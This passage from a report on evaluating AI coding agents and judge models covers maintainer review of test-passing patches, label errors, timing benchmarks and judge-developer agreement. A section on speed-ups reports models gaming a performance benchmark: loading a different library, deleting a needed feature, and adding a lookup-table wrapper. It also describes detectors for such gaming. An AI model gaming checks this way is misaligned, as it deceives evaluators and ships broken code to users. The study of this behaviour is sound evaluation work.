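SWE-bench prevents this kind of fitting by withholding the tests. Developers using a coding agent usually can't withhold all of their tests, because the agent needs to run the project's tests while it works, but they can keep some back for a final check.

### What maintainers reject

Some faults remain even when the tests are fair, thorough and hidden. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers, the people who run a project, would accept patches that pass its tests. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, a documentation tool, and pytest, a testing tool. Together they reviewed 296 patches by AI models. The main sample was the 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31, which had failed, were used to check for false rejections.

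The patches in the main sample came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which all attempted the same 95 issues. METR placed each patch in a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub as they would any other pull request, and either accepted it or requested changes. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it, although the style could give them a clue. METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which favored the models.

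The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Because this shows that maintainers' rejections are noisy, METR adjusted the models' acceptance rates by dividing them by 0.68. For example, an acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%.

The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. METR assumed the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, so both average rates below are shares of all attempts.

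| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass the tests | 58% | 58% |
| Patches that maintainers accept | 23% | 33% |
| Gap | 35 points | 24 points |

Of the patches that passed the tests, maintainers accepted about 39% before the adjustment and 58% after it. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of them, even allowing for noise.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers rejected merged human patches by chance and would reject equally good AI patches just as often. But projects also raise their standards over time, so a maintainer might have good reason to reject an old patch today. The baseline comes from only 47 patches. A simple 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, which alone would still leave an adjusted gap of between 16 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

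The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs, some fixed it but broke other code, and others worked but had quality problems, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. These reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more patches that didn't do what they were meant to do. With Claude 4 Opus, the change was mainly fewer test failures and more patches with only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

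The 24-point gap therefore reflects more than style. A better test suite could catch the bugs and broken features, and only the quality complaints are clearly beyond ordinary tests. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable. Counting patches rated at least 80% of the way there as successes still left an unadjusted gap of 23.8 points, so many of the rejected patches needed more than small corrections.

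The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Each project had one or two maintainers reviewing the code, so these differences may reflect the reviewers as much as the code. METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result is fragile. When the analysis included only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

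False rejections appeared to be rare. Among the 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, maintainers found only one issue for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. This rate looks far lower than those in the audits by OpenAI and Datacurve, but METR had not chosen these patches at random, and OpenAI looked specifically at tasks that a model kept failing, which are more likely to have unfair tests.

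METR lists several limits of its study, which covered only part of one benchmark and one way of running the models. The maintainers had no automated checks, and they may have recognized patches that their own projects had merged. Each model had only one attempt, while a human contributor can respond to comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

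### What wrong labels do to a judge's score

When a suite supplies the labels for evaluating judge models, its errors become errors in their scores. Take a benchmark of pairs, each with one program labeled correct and one labeled incorrect. Suppose that in a share e of the pairs, the program labeled correct is really wrong. Both programs are then faulty and the judge has no right answer to find. If it picks at random on those pairs and has accuracy a on the others, its measured accuracy is

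a(1 − e) + e/2.

With e at 8%, a perfect judge scores 0.92 + 0.04 = 96%. The 8% is an illustration, not a measurement of any benchmark. The table shows the effect of other values.

| Share of wrong labels (e) | Perfect judge | Judge with a true accuracy of 90% | Judge with a true accuracy of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 90% − 20 points = 70% |
| 8% | 96% | 86.8% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 90% | 82% | 66% |
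| 40% | 80% | 74% | 62% |

Wrong labels lower the scores of good judges most, which makes them harder to tell apart from weaker ones. When e is 40%, the 20-point gap between the last two judges shrinks to 12 points. Wrong labels also account for a larger share of a better judge's apparent mistakes. When e is 8%, a judge that is right on 98% of sound pairs scores about 94%, and more than two thirds of its apparent mistakes come from the labels.

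The values of 20% and 40% match the shares of passing solutions in which LeetCode found errors on medium and hard problems, respectively. CodeJudgeBench also uses LiveCodeBench's tests, but on programs written by other models, so its error rate could be quite different. If that rate is close to these figures on difficult problems, wrong labels account for some of the judges' low scores there.

The formula depends on the judge picking at random when both programs are wrong. If the judge instead prefers the program that fails on fewer inputs, which is probably the one that passed the tests, it scores higher than the formula predicts. Both labels in a pair can also be wrong, if the test suite misses a fault in one program and rejects the other even though it is correct, and a perfect judge is marked wrong on every such pair.

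Judgments of single programs are not protected from chance in this way. If 8% of the programs labeled correct are actually faulty, a perfect judge will reject those programs and appear to have a false-rejection rate of 8%. Farrag's corrected labels show that an error this large can occur in practice.

### What would settle how far to trust a suite

A general error rate for tests is a poor guide to any particular suite. To measure a suite's error rates, its owner would need to randomly sample patches that passed and patches that failed, then check which verdicts were wrong. OpenAI's audit of difficult tasks was a good way to find out what goes wrong but a poor way to estimate how often. The sampled patches should also vary. In a benchmark for generated test suites described by Wu and colleagues, the best configuration produced tests that failed on the original bug and passed on the developer's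 fix for 59% of tasks. The figure fell to 9% when the suite also had to give the right verdict on every sampled patch by other authors. The reference verdicts for those patches came from the benchmarks' official tests, so some of them may be wrong too.

Reviewers should have to support each claim that a test suite is wrong by running code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies this rule in an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Two models and their coding agents examined 2,265 tasks. An agent had to support a claim that a suite was too strict with a different fix that the tests rejected, and a claim that it was too lenient with a patch that passed and an input that exposed the patch's fault. A model still judged whether the alternative fix was reasonable, so a project's maintainer should decide the doubtful cases.

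Some cases will stay doubtful. In another study that Wu and colleagues discuss, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 118. Auditors should therefore report undecided patches separately and give the error rate with and without them, because forcing every patch into "correct" or "incorrect" would hide this disagreement. They should also check that the software records test results properly. Wu and colleagues cite an audit in which correcting the program that reads the test logs changed the verdicts on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified.

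The sample has to be fairly large. If reviewers find no faults in 100 randomly chosen passing patches, the true share of faulty ones could still be about 3%. Ruling out a share above 1% takes about 300 patches in which reviewers find no faults.

The result would apply only to patches like those in the sample, because the share of passing patches that are faulty depends on who writes them. Based on Datacurve's two error rates for SWE-Bench Pro, about 3% of passing patches are wrong when a model gets 80% of its patches right, compared with 31% when it gets 20% right. This assumes that the tests catch both models' mistakes equally well. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to catch, so the owner would need to repeat the audit when a new model starts writing the patches.

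## Whether speed and memory use must be measured

A program can pass a thorough and fair test suite and still be too slow to use. On a list of 100,000 numbers in which no two add up to the target, Program A's inner loop runs 10 billion times, and even a version that tried each pair only once would make about five billion comparisons. Program B makes 100,000 look-ups. If every step took 50 nanoseconds, A would need more than eight minutes and B about a hundredth of a second, including the time to build its set. On a list of ten numbers, both would finish within a few millionths of a second, far less than Python takes to start. B uses more memory, since its set of 100,000 numbers takes up about four megabytes that A doesn't need.

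This comparison has a flaw, since B gives wrong answers. A fair one would use a repaired B that keeps the set.

### What a fair measurement needs

The usual score is the speed-up over a reference program:

speed-up = reference's running time / program's running time.

The repaired B has a speed-up over A of about 50,000 on the long list and 5 on the list of ten, based on the step counts above. Both figures are correct, so a speed-up means little without a description of the input.

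In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) time only programs that have passed a correctness check. They also had to look for problems whose solutions differ measurably in speed. Of 1,973 LeetCode problems, 886 passed their filters, one of which required a gap of at least 10 milliseconds between fast and slow accepted solutions. They kept the 99 with the largest relative speed differences, divided equally among easy, medium and hard problems.

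Programs also need to be timed repeatedly on a controlled machine. When Rua and colleagues submitted the same program to LeetCode's judge five times, the longest reading was typically 1.26 times the shortest, and in the worst case 8.5 times. On their own machine, which ran one program at a time, the typical variation was 1.3%. They time each program seven times on that machine and call two LeetCode solutions tied if their times differ by less than 1.7%.

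Some benchmarks measure speed without using clock time. According to Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, PIE simulates the hardware and EvalPerf uses the processor's own counters, but neither approach scales to large projects.

Without such precautions, a reported speed-up may be noise. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that re-timed programs from four benchmarks 30 times each. Only 6.11% of the programs labeled as fast were significantly faster than their references. HPCAgent-Bench itself counts a difference in speed only if it passes a statistical test, and otherwise records the speed-up as 1.

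### Timing single programs

*EffiBench-X* compares models' solutions with human ones on 623 programming-contest problems in six languages. Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EffiBench-X*, give each problem 100 generated tests, including large inputs, and run each solution in a container with its own processor cores. The score for a correct solution is

time score = min(1, best human time / model's time),

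and a solution that fails any test scores zero. They score peak memory in the same way. A third score uses memory added up over the whole run, so holding 100 megabytes for two seconds counts the same as holding 200 for one. Each measure has its own human reference, chosen as the best available on that measure. Where a language had no human solution, a model translated one.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages by dividing each score by the share of problems solved.

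| Model | Problems solved | Time score | Time score on solved problems | Peak-memory score on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70.4% | 62.2% | 88% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.8% | 61.3% | 84% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 47.8% | 60% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.2% | 47.8% | 85% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 36.7% | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 24.5% | 56% | 98% |

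Qing and colleagues conclude that even the best model, Qwen3-32B, reaches only about 62% of human efficiency. But it failed 30% of the problems, so most of the 38 missing points come from incorrect programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced more correct solutions, but they were slower, and the combined score doesn't show this difference. The last two columns don't rank the models fairly either, because a weak model may solve only the easier problems.

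Rua and colleagues avoid the mixture by comparing two models only on problems that both solved in the same language. They tested 13 models, including several released in 2026, and 12 of them passed more than 90% of their attempts at the LeetCode problems. But solutions by the slowest model, Grok 4.6, took 1.6 times as long on average as those by the fastest, GPT-6 Astra. On ten programs that require heavy computation, the largest gap was a factor of 3.6. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that optimize code in several steps. Their code was correct in 94.3% of the steps, and most steps that missed full credit gave correct code that was too slow.

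Memory use distinguished the models much less well than speed did. On the LeetCode problems, every model won between 49% and 51% of its comparisons on peak memory, perhaps because the language's runtime uses most of the memory. Small programs like these may not need a memory score. On the ten heavier programs, however, GPT-6 Astra used significantly less memory than some of the other models.

### Timing changes to whole projects

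Other benchmarks ask an agent to speed up existing software. They start from a change that made a real project faster, restore the code to its earlier state and compare the agent's patch with the expert's. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, express the result as

speed ratio = agent's speed-up / expert's speed-up.

If the expert made a task run five times as fast and the agent made it run 1.2 times as fast, the ratio is 1.2 / 5 = 0.24. The table also includes SWE-Perf, as *SWE-Opt* (2026) describes it.

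| Benchmark | Tasks | What it times | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | Several performance tests, some hidden from the agent | Share of tasks on which the agent reaches at least 95% of the expert's performance |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | One workload, which the agent can see | Harmonic mean of the speed ratios |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | Performance-related unit tests | Improvement in running time |

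The choice of average can determine whether a patch appears to make code faster or slower. Suppose a patch makes one test ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster. The geometric mean of the two speedups, 0.1 and 1,000, is 10, which looks like a large improvement. Shetty and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean, which is 2 / (1/0.1 + 1/1,000), or about 0.2, so one large gain can't hide a serious slowdown.

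When Shetty and colleagues published GSO in May 2025, no model succeeded on even 5% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25%, according to GSO's winter update (2025). Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 42.4% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%. The list doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

SWE-fficiency's scores look much worse. Claude Opus 4.5 leads the published results with 0.225, followed by GPT-5 with 0.157 and GPT-5.2 with 0.148. Yet GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of the tasks and Opus 4.5 on 43%. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the worst results. On one task, the expert made the workload about 249,000 times faster, and an agent that fails it gets the minimum ratio of 0.001. Even if the agent matched the expert on the other 497 tasks, its overall score would be 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33.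 The average is therefore a poor measure of how an agent does on a typical task.

Researchers disagree about whether such results hold on other machines. Shetty and colleagues found that GSO's success rates were stable across machines as long as each task had enough resources. Budanaz and colleagues cite an audit in which the experts' patches still had a measurable effect on only 39 of GSO's 102 tasks and 11 of SWE-Perf's 140. On the remaining tasks, an agent can match the expert by changing nothing, so anyone who uses these benchmarks on a new machine should time the experts' patches there first.

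### Speed-ups no maintainer would accept

A patch can be unacceptable even when its measured speed-up is real. One GSO task concerns a data library that can copy an unbroken run of rows about 100 times faster than it can collect rows one by one. The expert's patch compares every requested row number with a counter to confirm that the run is unbroken. Claude Sonnet 4.5's patch checks only the first, middle and last numbers. If asked for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, it would return rows 0 to 4. The tests missed this because they used random row numbers, which almost never pass the three-number check. A weak suite misses Program B's fault in the same way.

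*Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) describes using GPT-5 to look for such patches. GPT-5 receives the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a rubric for telling genuine improvements from attempts to game the benchmark. It judges each case several times, and the majority verdict is final.

The detector classed 30% of all attempts as gaming, and 18% of attempts were gaming that passed the correctness tests. GSO's speed requirement removed most of these, leaving between 1% and 5%. When the leaderboard deducted them, o3 fell from second place to sixth. Shetty and Jain give three more examples:

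- **A different library.** o3 made Python load a separate copy of the numerical library NumPy, so the benchmark never timed the code that o3 was supposed to improve.
- **A deleted feature.** A Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a data-validation library, by removing code that users need to save certain objects to a file.
- **A lookup table.** GPT-5 replaced NumPy's exponential function with a wrapper that looks up stored answers for one small number format and passes everything else to the old function.

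A program can detect the swapped library, and a better test would expose the deleted feature. The lookup table is harder to judge, because storing answers is a legitimate technique. The patch is objectionable because it replaces a public function for everyone to speed up one format, and loses some of the function's normal behavior. Someone has to read the patch to see this.

Shetty and Jain refined the detector by checking hundreds of the cases it had flagged. Such checks can reveal false accusations but not missed cases, and Shetty and Jain don't publish an error rate for either. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared a model judge with human reviewers on contest problems and found the judge highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. Extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Results on whole projects may be worse, as they were in the *ImpossibleBench*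 experiments.

Measuring speed can help decide which code needs reading. Rua and colleagues flag any solution at least twice as fast as the median of the others for the same problem and language. On the ten heavier programs, this rule exposed five shortcuts, including a Python solution that compiled and ran C code. The other four were supposed to build large trees but calculated the final answer from a formula, which made them 22 to 262 times faster than the fastest solution that took no shortcut. The rule fails when most solutions use the same trick. It caught only 13 of 31 LeetCode solutions that stored answers between repeated calls, because many of the comparison solutions did the same.

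Changing the inputs between runs deals with stored answers more directly. In Budanaz and colleagues' experiments, one program appeared to be 5,309 times faster than the reference on reused inputs, but only 20 times faster on new ones.

### What a reader can add

An experienced programmer can see from the nested loops in Program A that doubling the length of the list will roughly quadruple the work. In the repaired Program B, doubling the length only doubles the work. This growth rate, called complexity, is the same on any machine, and a reader can work it out from the code without creating a long list.

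Someone reading the code can also think of inputs that a test generator would miss. Python's sets are fast because they spread numbers across many storage slots, but someone who knows how the slots are assigned can choose numbers that map to the same ones. The repaired B then has to search through many of those numbers for each look-up, and can lose most of its advantage over A. Random lists will almost never trigger this slowdown, just as random inputs missed the slow case that Arbiter found.

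*BigO(Bench)* (2025) tests whether a model can read a problem and a human solution and predict how the solution's time and memory use grow with input size. The benchmark grades these predictions against answers from software that runs each solution and infers the growth from measured time and memory use.

Knowing how running time grows with input size often isn't enough to say which program is faster. Qing and colleagues classified the causes of slow code written by three models. A poor growth rate accounted for 37% of cases for GPT-4o, 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the other cases involved repeated calculations, clumsy implementation or slow input and output, whose effect on speed depends on details of the language and machine. Trained judges can detect some of these differences, but even the largest Themis model chose wrongly in 15% of pairs.

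Reading code is even less reliable for finding where a large project spends its time. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues found that more than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the results of a profiler, a tool that interrupts a running program 100 times a second to record what it is doing. The system also ran relevant tests after each attempt and asked for further improvements. With GPT-5.1, the share of patches that matched the expert was 39.2% on GSO, up from 19.6% for an ordinary agent, and 74% on 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, up from 26%. The extra attempts and tests probably account for some of the improvement. The gain on SWE-fficiency may be larger partly because the agent could see the workload that the benchmark would time and optimize for exactly that.

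### What measurement can settle

Once the inputs and the machine are fixed, measurement can settle which of two correct programs is faster or uses less memory, and whether a patch matches an expert's. A reader's prediction is useful for choosing what to measure. It may be enough on its own when the lists are long and the growth rates differ as much as those of A and the repaired B.

No measurement can show that a program is the fastest possible, because a faster one may exist that nobody has found. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, therefore class efficiency among the preferences that have no verifiable best answer. An expert's program may not be the fastest either. Shetty and colleagues describe a task in which the human developer had only added a simple check, while o4-mini changed how a library reads image files so that the work grew in proportion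 to the size of the input instead of its square.

People also have to decide which inputs matter and how much memory or readability a gain in speed is worth. Rua and colleagues do not combine time, energy and memory into one score because their relative importance differs between a phone and a data center. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that GSO's score leaves out memory, maintainability and whether the code follows the language's conventions. In one SWE-fficiency task, GPT-5 mini's patch made an operation 1.98 times as fast, compared with 1.38 times for the expert's, but Ma, Hashemi and colleagues present it as an example of code that is harder to maintain. The benchmark gives the faster patch a higher score, though a maintainer might prefer the expert's. If a project only checks lists of ten numbers, its maintainer can reasonably choose whichever of A and the repaired B is easier to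 read.

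## Whether judge models and developers agree about code quality

On short lists, the choice between Program A and the repaired Program B is a matter of taste. A judge model will readily choose one, but researchers need something to compare its choice with to find out whether it is useful.

### What could serve as the right answer

The simplest standard is a developer's choice. Researchers show someone two pieces of code and record which one they prefer. Companies collect similar signals from their products. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes using developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of comments from Copilot, which now does more than one in five code reviews on the site. These judgments are easy to collect, but people often make them in seconds, before anyone has had to maintain the code.

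In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) check whether the author of a pull request fixes the problems that a review tool points out. They have collected more than 500,000 pull requests covering 18 tools. They argue that the pull request's author decides what to fix, whereas the annotators in other benchmarks are outsiders. But an author may ignore a good comment because of a deadline, and the method can't measure problems that no tool mentioned. Two of the co-authors work for Greptile and Augment, which sell review tools.

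A merge decision should carry more weight, since the maintainer has to maintain the code. But in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that had already been merged. Many approvals also show little sign of review. In Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), which covers 77,949 merged pull requests, 62% of approvals contained no words, and only one pull request in 23 had received a request for changes. A reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without comment, but 509 approvals came too quickly for anyone to have read the code. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes people on code changes, so it has an interest in showing that reviewers don't read them.

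Experts can also agree on a rubric or a list of faults. According to *OpenCodeReview* (2026), more than 80 senior engineers checked the 1,505 review comments in the AACR-Bench benchmark in three rounds. Repeated checking removes careless labels, but the final list may not show how much the engineers disagreed at first. Other projects may also have different conventions. A written criterion can leave unclear how serious a fault is, as in the `LOG_WARNING()` case.

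The closest measure of maintainability is the effort that later maintenance takes. If two versions of a program do the same job, the better one should take less time to change and produce fewer new faults. This evidence takes months or years to collect and is easy to misread, because developers keep changing a popular feature even when it is well written, and terrible code takes no effort to maintain if nobody changes it.

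### Agreement beyond chance

Developers disagree with one another about code quality, so a judge's rate of agreement with them means little unless we also know how often they agree with each other. A judge that matches a developer's choice 70% of the time is a poor substitute for a developer if two developers match 95% of the time, but it agrees as often as another developer would if two developers also match only 70% of the time.

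The percentage can also mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a judge and a developer each accept or reject the same 100 patches:

| | Developer accepts | Developer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 patches, which sounds good. But both accept nearly everything, so they would agree on most patches even if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

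κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is the chance that both accept plus the chance that both reject, given how often each does so. Here it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose a second developer also accepts 80 of the patches and agrees with the first on 84. The expected agreement is 0.68 and kappa is 0.5. The judge's raw agreement is only four points lower than the second developer's, but its kappa is less than half as high.

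When a judge chooses between two programs and picks each position equally often, the agreement expected by chance is 50%. Kappa is then twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5.

### Thirteen judges and developers' choices

Mittal and colleagues compared judges with developers in three kinds of work, using about 500 choices from each:

- **Completion.** An extension to the code editor VS Code shows a developer two suggestions, and the developer accepts one.
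- **Editing.** The developer highlights some code, describes a change and picks one of two edited versions.
- **Chat.** A user of the website Chatbot Arena asks for code and votes for one of two replies.

Language models wrote all the answers. For completions, Mittal and colleagues kept only cases where the developer took the second suggestion, because people may accept the first without looking at the second. This removes some careless choices, but it also removes the choices of developers who read both and preferred the first.

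The 13 judges were seven general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, four models trained as judges, and two reward models. Each saw every pair in both orders. For each kind of work, the table shows the judge with the highest accuracy, not counting pairs on which it changed its verdict or gave no valid one. The share of pairs kept is calculated from the published accuracies. The last column shows how often a majority of human annotators agreed with the developer.

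| Kind of work | Best judge | Accuracy on pairs kept | Share of pairs kept | Annotators' majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 82% | 83.3% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic 70B | 56.1% | 57% | 66.7% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 70B | 67.4% | 36% | 70.0% |

Mittal and colleagues conclude that the best judges are only 6 to 18 points better than guessing. Even this margin overstates their performance, because it excludes the pairs on which a judge gave contradictory verdicts. Atla Selene 1 gave a usable verdict on barely a third of the chat pairs.

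Human annotators seem to predict users' choices better than judge models do for completion, but the results don't establish a difference for chat. The best judges reach a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.36 for completion, 0.12 for editing and 0.35 for chat, while the annotators reach 0.67, 0.33 and 0.40. The annotators judged only 30 examples of each kind. For chat, they agreed with the user on 21 of them (70%), with a 95% interval of about 52% to 83%.

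Mittal and colleagues report that annotators led GPT-5 mini by 12.4 points in chat on a stricter score, which counts a judge's changed verdicts as errors. GPT-5 mini was the best judge on that score, and giving it half credit for those verdicts shrinks the lead to about six points. The low figures for editing are harder to attribute to the judges alone, because the annotators also disagreed with the developer about a third of the time. Unlike the developer, they had to guess what the rest of the project needed.

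Training a model as a judge didn't reliably help. Skywork Critic scored 93.3% on RewardBench, a general benchmark for judges and reward models, but only 63.3% on completions, even excluding pairs on which its verdict changed. Some specialized judges had context windows too small for the longer prompts. On completions, Atla Selene 1 scored 47.3% by the stricter rule when the whole prompt fitted and 18.2% when the researchers had to cut it. All 13 judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

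### What judges and developers value

To explain the disagreements, Mittal and colleagues estimated how much weight each side gives to different qualities:

1. GPT-4o described how the answers in sample pairs differed, and three engineers explained their own preferences. A model merged these comments into a list of criteria for each kind of work.
2. GPT-5.1 compared the answers in every pair on each criterion. The score s is 1 if the second answer is better, −1 if the first is better and 0 if they are equal. If the result changed when the order was swapped, the score was set to 0.
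3. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the developers' choices and another to each judge's.

With k criteria, the core of each statistical model is

P(second answer preferred) = σ(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + βₖsₖ),

where σ is the same function as in the Themis training loss. Each β is the weight of one criterion. For example, suppose two answers differ only in clarity, which has a weight of 0.7 for developers and 0.2 for a judge. Developers would then choose the clearer answer 67% of the time and the judge 55% of the time.

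Across the three kinds of work, the judges as a group differed significantly from developers on eight criteria. In code completion, they gave too much weight to whether the code's function and logic matched the task and too little to whether it was explicit and clear. In code edits, they also undervalued clarity. In chat, they gave too much weight to explanations of the code and too little to details specific to the user's problem. Judges tended to prefer longer explanations, while users preferred shorter ones.

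One completion task asked for a function that counts, for each day, how many consecutive previous days had a share price no higher than that day's. One suggestion handled every day inside a loop, while the other set the first day's answer separately and started the loop on the second day. The developer chose the second suggestion, which Mittal and colleagues consider more explicit. Five of the eight judge models that gave consistent verdicts chose the first. Their choice is defensible because the second suggestion writes an answer for the first day even if the list of prices is empty, unless other code guards against that.

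A judge that disagrees with a developer is therefore not always mistaken, but it would be a poor guide to what that developer wants. The weights also depend on GPT-5.1's judgments of which answer is clearer. Its scores were stable, with a correlation of 0.91 between two runs, but consistent scores can still differ from developers' judgments of clarity. The weights show which qualities are associated with a preference, not which ones cause it.

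### From models' opinions to reviewers' comments

Earlier work on coding preferences often used labels from a model. *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate answers from 14 models on five criteria, including readability and coding style. This produced a large training set cheaply, but a judge that agrees with these labels is rating code as GPT-3.5 does, and developers may rate it differently. Later work used records of what developers did. Paul and colleagues took most of their readability pairs from accepted commits, though their largest model did much worse on fixes from another source. Mittal and colleagues used developers' choices, and several benchmarks from 2026 use code reviews.

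Reviewing a patch is harder than choosing between two programs, because the reviewer has to find the problems and decide which ones deserve a comment. Benchmarks compare the reviewer's comments with a list of known issues. Recall is the share of known issues that the reviewer found, and precision is the share of the reviewer's comments that match a known issue. A language model usually decides whether a comment and an issue describe the same problem.

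*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether models could find the issues that people had flagged in 350 pull requests. Eight models that saw only the changed lines found between 15% and 31% of them. The model that graded the reviews was fairly reliable, with a kappa of 0.75 in a validation check. The kappa doesn't measure whether the human reviewers flagged everything important, and a model that found a real problem they hadn't flagged would get no credit for it.

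### ReviewBench and the source of its answers

GitHub released its own benchmark in October 2026. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026), in *ReviewBench*, describe it as having representative pull requests, "multi-source ground truth" and a calibrated evaluation. It contains 219 pull requests from open-source projects. (LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, has an unrelated benchmark with the same name.)

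Combining several sources makes sense, because any one reviewer misses problems. But GitHub also sells Copilot's review service, and a key that draws on one tool's findings favors that tool. Suppose a set of pull requests contains 100 real issues. Tools X and Y each find 50 of them, with 25 in common, and people find 40, of which each tool found half. The benchmark's key consists of everything that X or the people found:

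| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Real issues found | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Issues found in the key | 50 of 70 (71%) | 35 of 70 (50%) |
| Real findings missing from the key | 0 | 15 |
| Score on the issues people found | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The tools are equally good, but X appears to be 21 points better. Y's precision is also lower because 15 of its correct comments count as false alarms. The tools tie if the benchmark counts only the issues that people found.

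Checking the model that grades the reviews wouldn't reveal this problem, because such a check measures how often the grader and people agree on whether a comment matches an issue in the key. In the example, a perfect grader would still give X 71% and Y 50%. A fair ranking of rival reviewers therefore needs to show how much of the key came from each source and give separate scores for the issues that no competing tool supplied. People should also check the comments that match nothing in the key, without knowing which tool wrote them.

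The source of the answer key matters less when a company compares versions of its own product. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), GitHub used ReviewBench to test whether reviewers built on different models work better together. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model arrangement caught 61.3%. This supports using more than one model to look for bugs, but it gives little information about style, because reviewers can usually agree on what counts as a critical bug.

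Results from other companies show that a tool's score can depend heavily on who runs the evaluation. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* reports that Greptile caught 82% of the bugs in its own evaluation. When Augment Code ran an evaluation on the same five projects, Greptile scored 45%. DeepSource competes with both companies, but the discrepancy is a good reason to distrust a ranking published by one of the companies in it.

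### Rubrics and model families

A detailed rubric might make judges agree more with developers by specifying what to look for, but there is little direct evidence for this. Naming the criterion in the prompt helped Themis a little on readability, and Raghavendra and colleagues tested their rubrics only on identifying working patches. Mittal and colleagues suggest putting their criteria into the judge's prompt but leave this for future work.

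A proper test would give the same judge the same pairs with a short prompt and with a detailed rubric, then compare both sets of verdicts with the choices of developers who hadn't helped write the rubric. The rubric could draw on the weights found by Mittal and colleagues. For chat, it could include an instruction not to reward long explanations. It would probably help less with edits, where even the annotators matched the developer only two thirds of the time. A rubric can correct a judge that uses the wrong criteria, but it can't predict which of two reasonable styles a particular developer prefers.

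Judges may also favor code written by their own model family, as Findeis and colleagues suspected of their GPT-based judges. Tests can expose this preference in judgments of correctness, but if a judge often prefers the style of its own family's code, the judge may be biased or that family may write better code.

Developers' choices can help to separate these explanations. For pairs with one program from the judge's family and one from another, the excess preference is

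share of pairs in which the judge picks its own family − share in which developers do.

Suppose developers pick code from the judge's own model family in 55% of pairs and the judge picks it in 65%. The ten-point gap could come from the judge's bias toward its own family, but all judges might overrate a feature that is common in that code, such as long explanations. A judge from an unrelated family should therefore rate the same pairs. If it also picks that code in 65% of them, bias toward the judge's own family is a poor explanation for the gap. The completions used by Mittal and colleagues would suit this test, since two different models wrote each pair.

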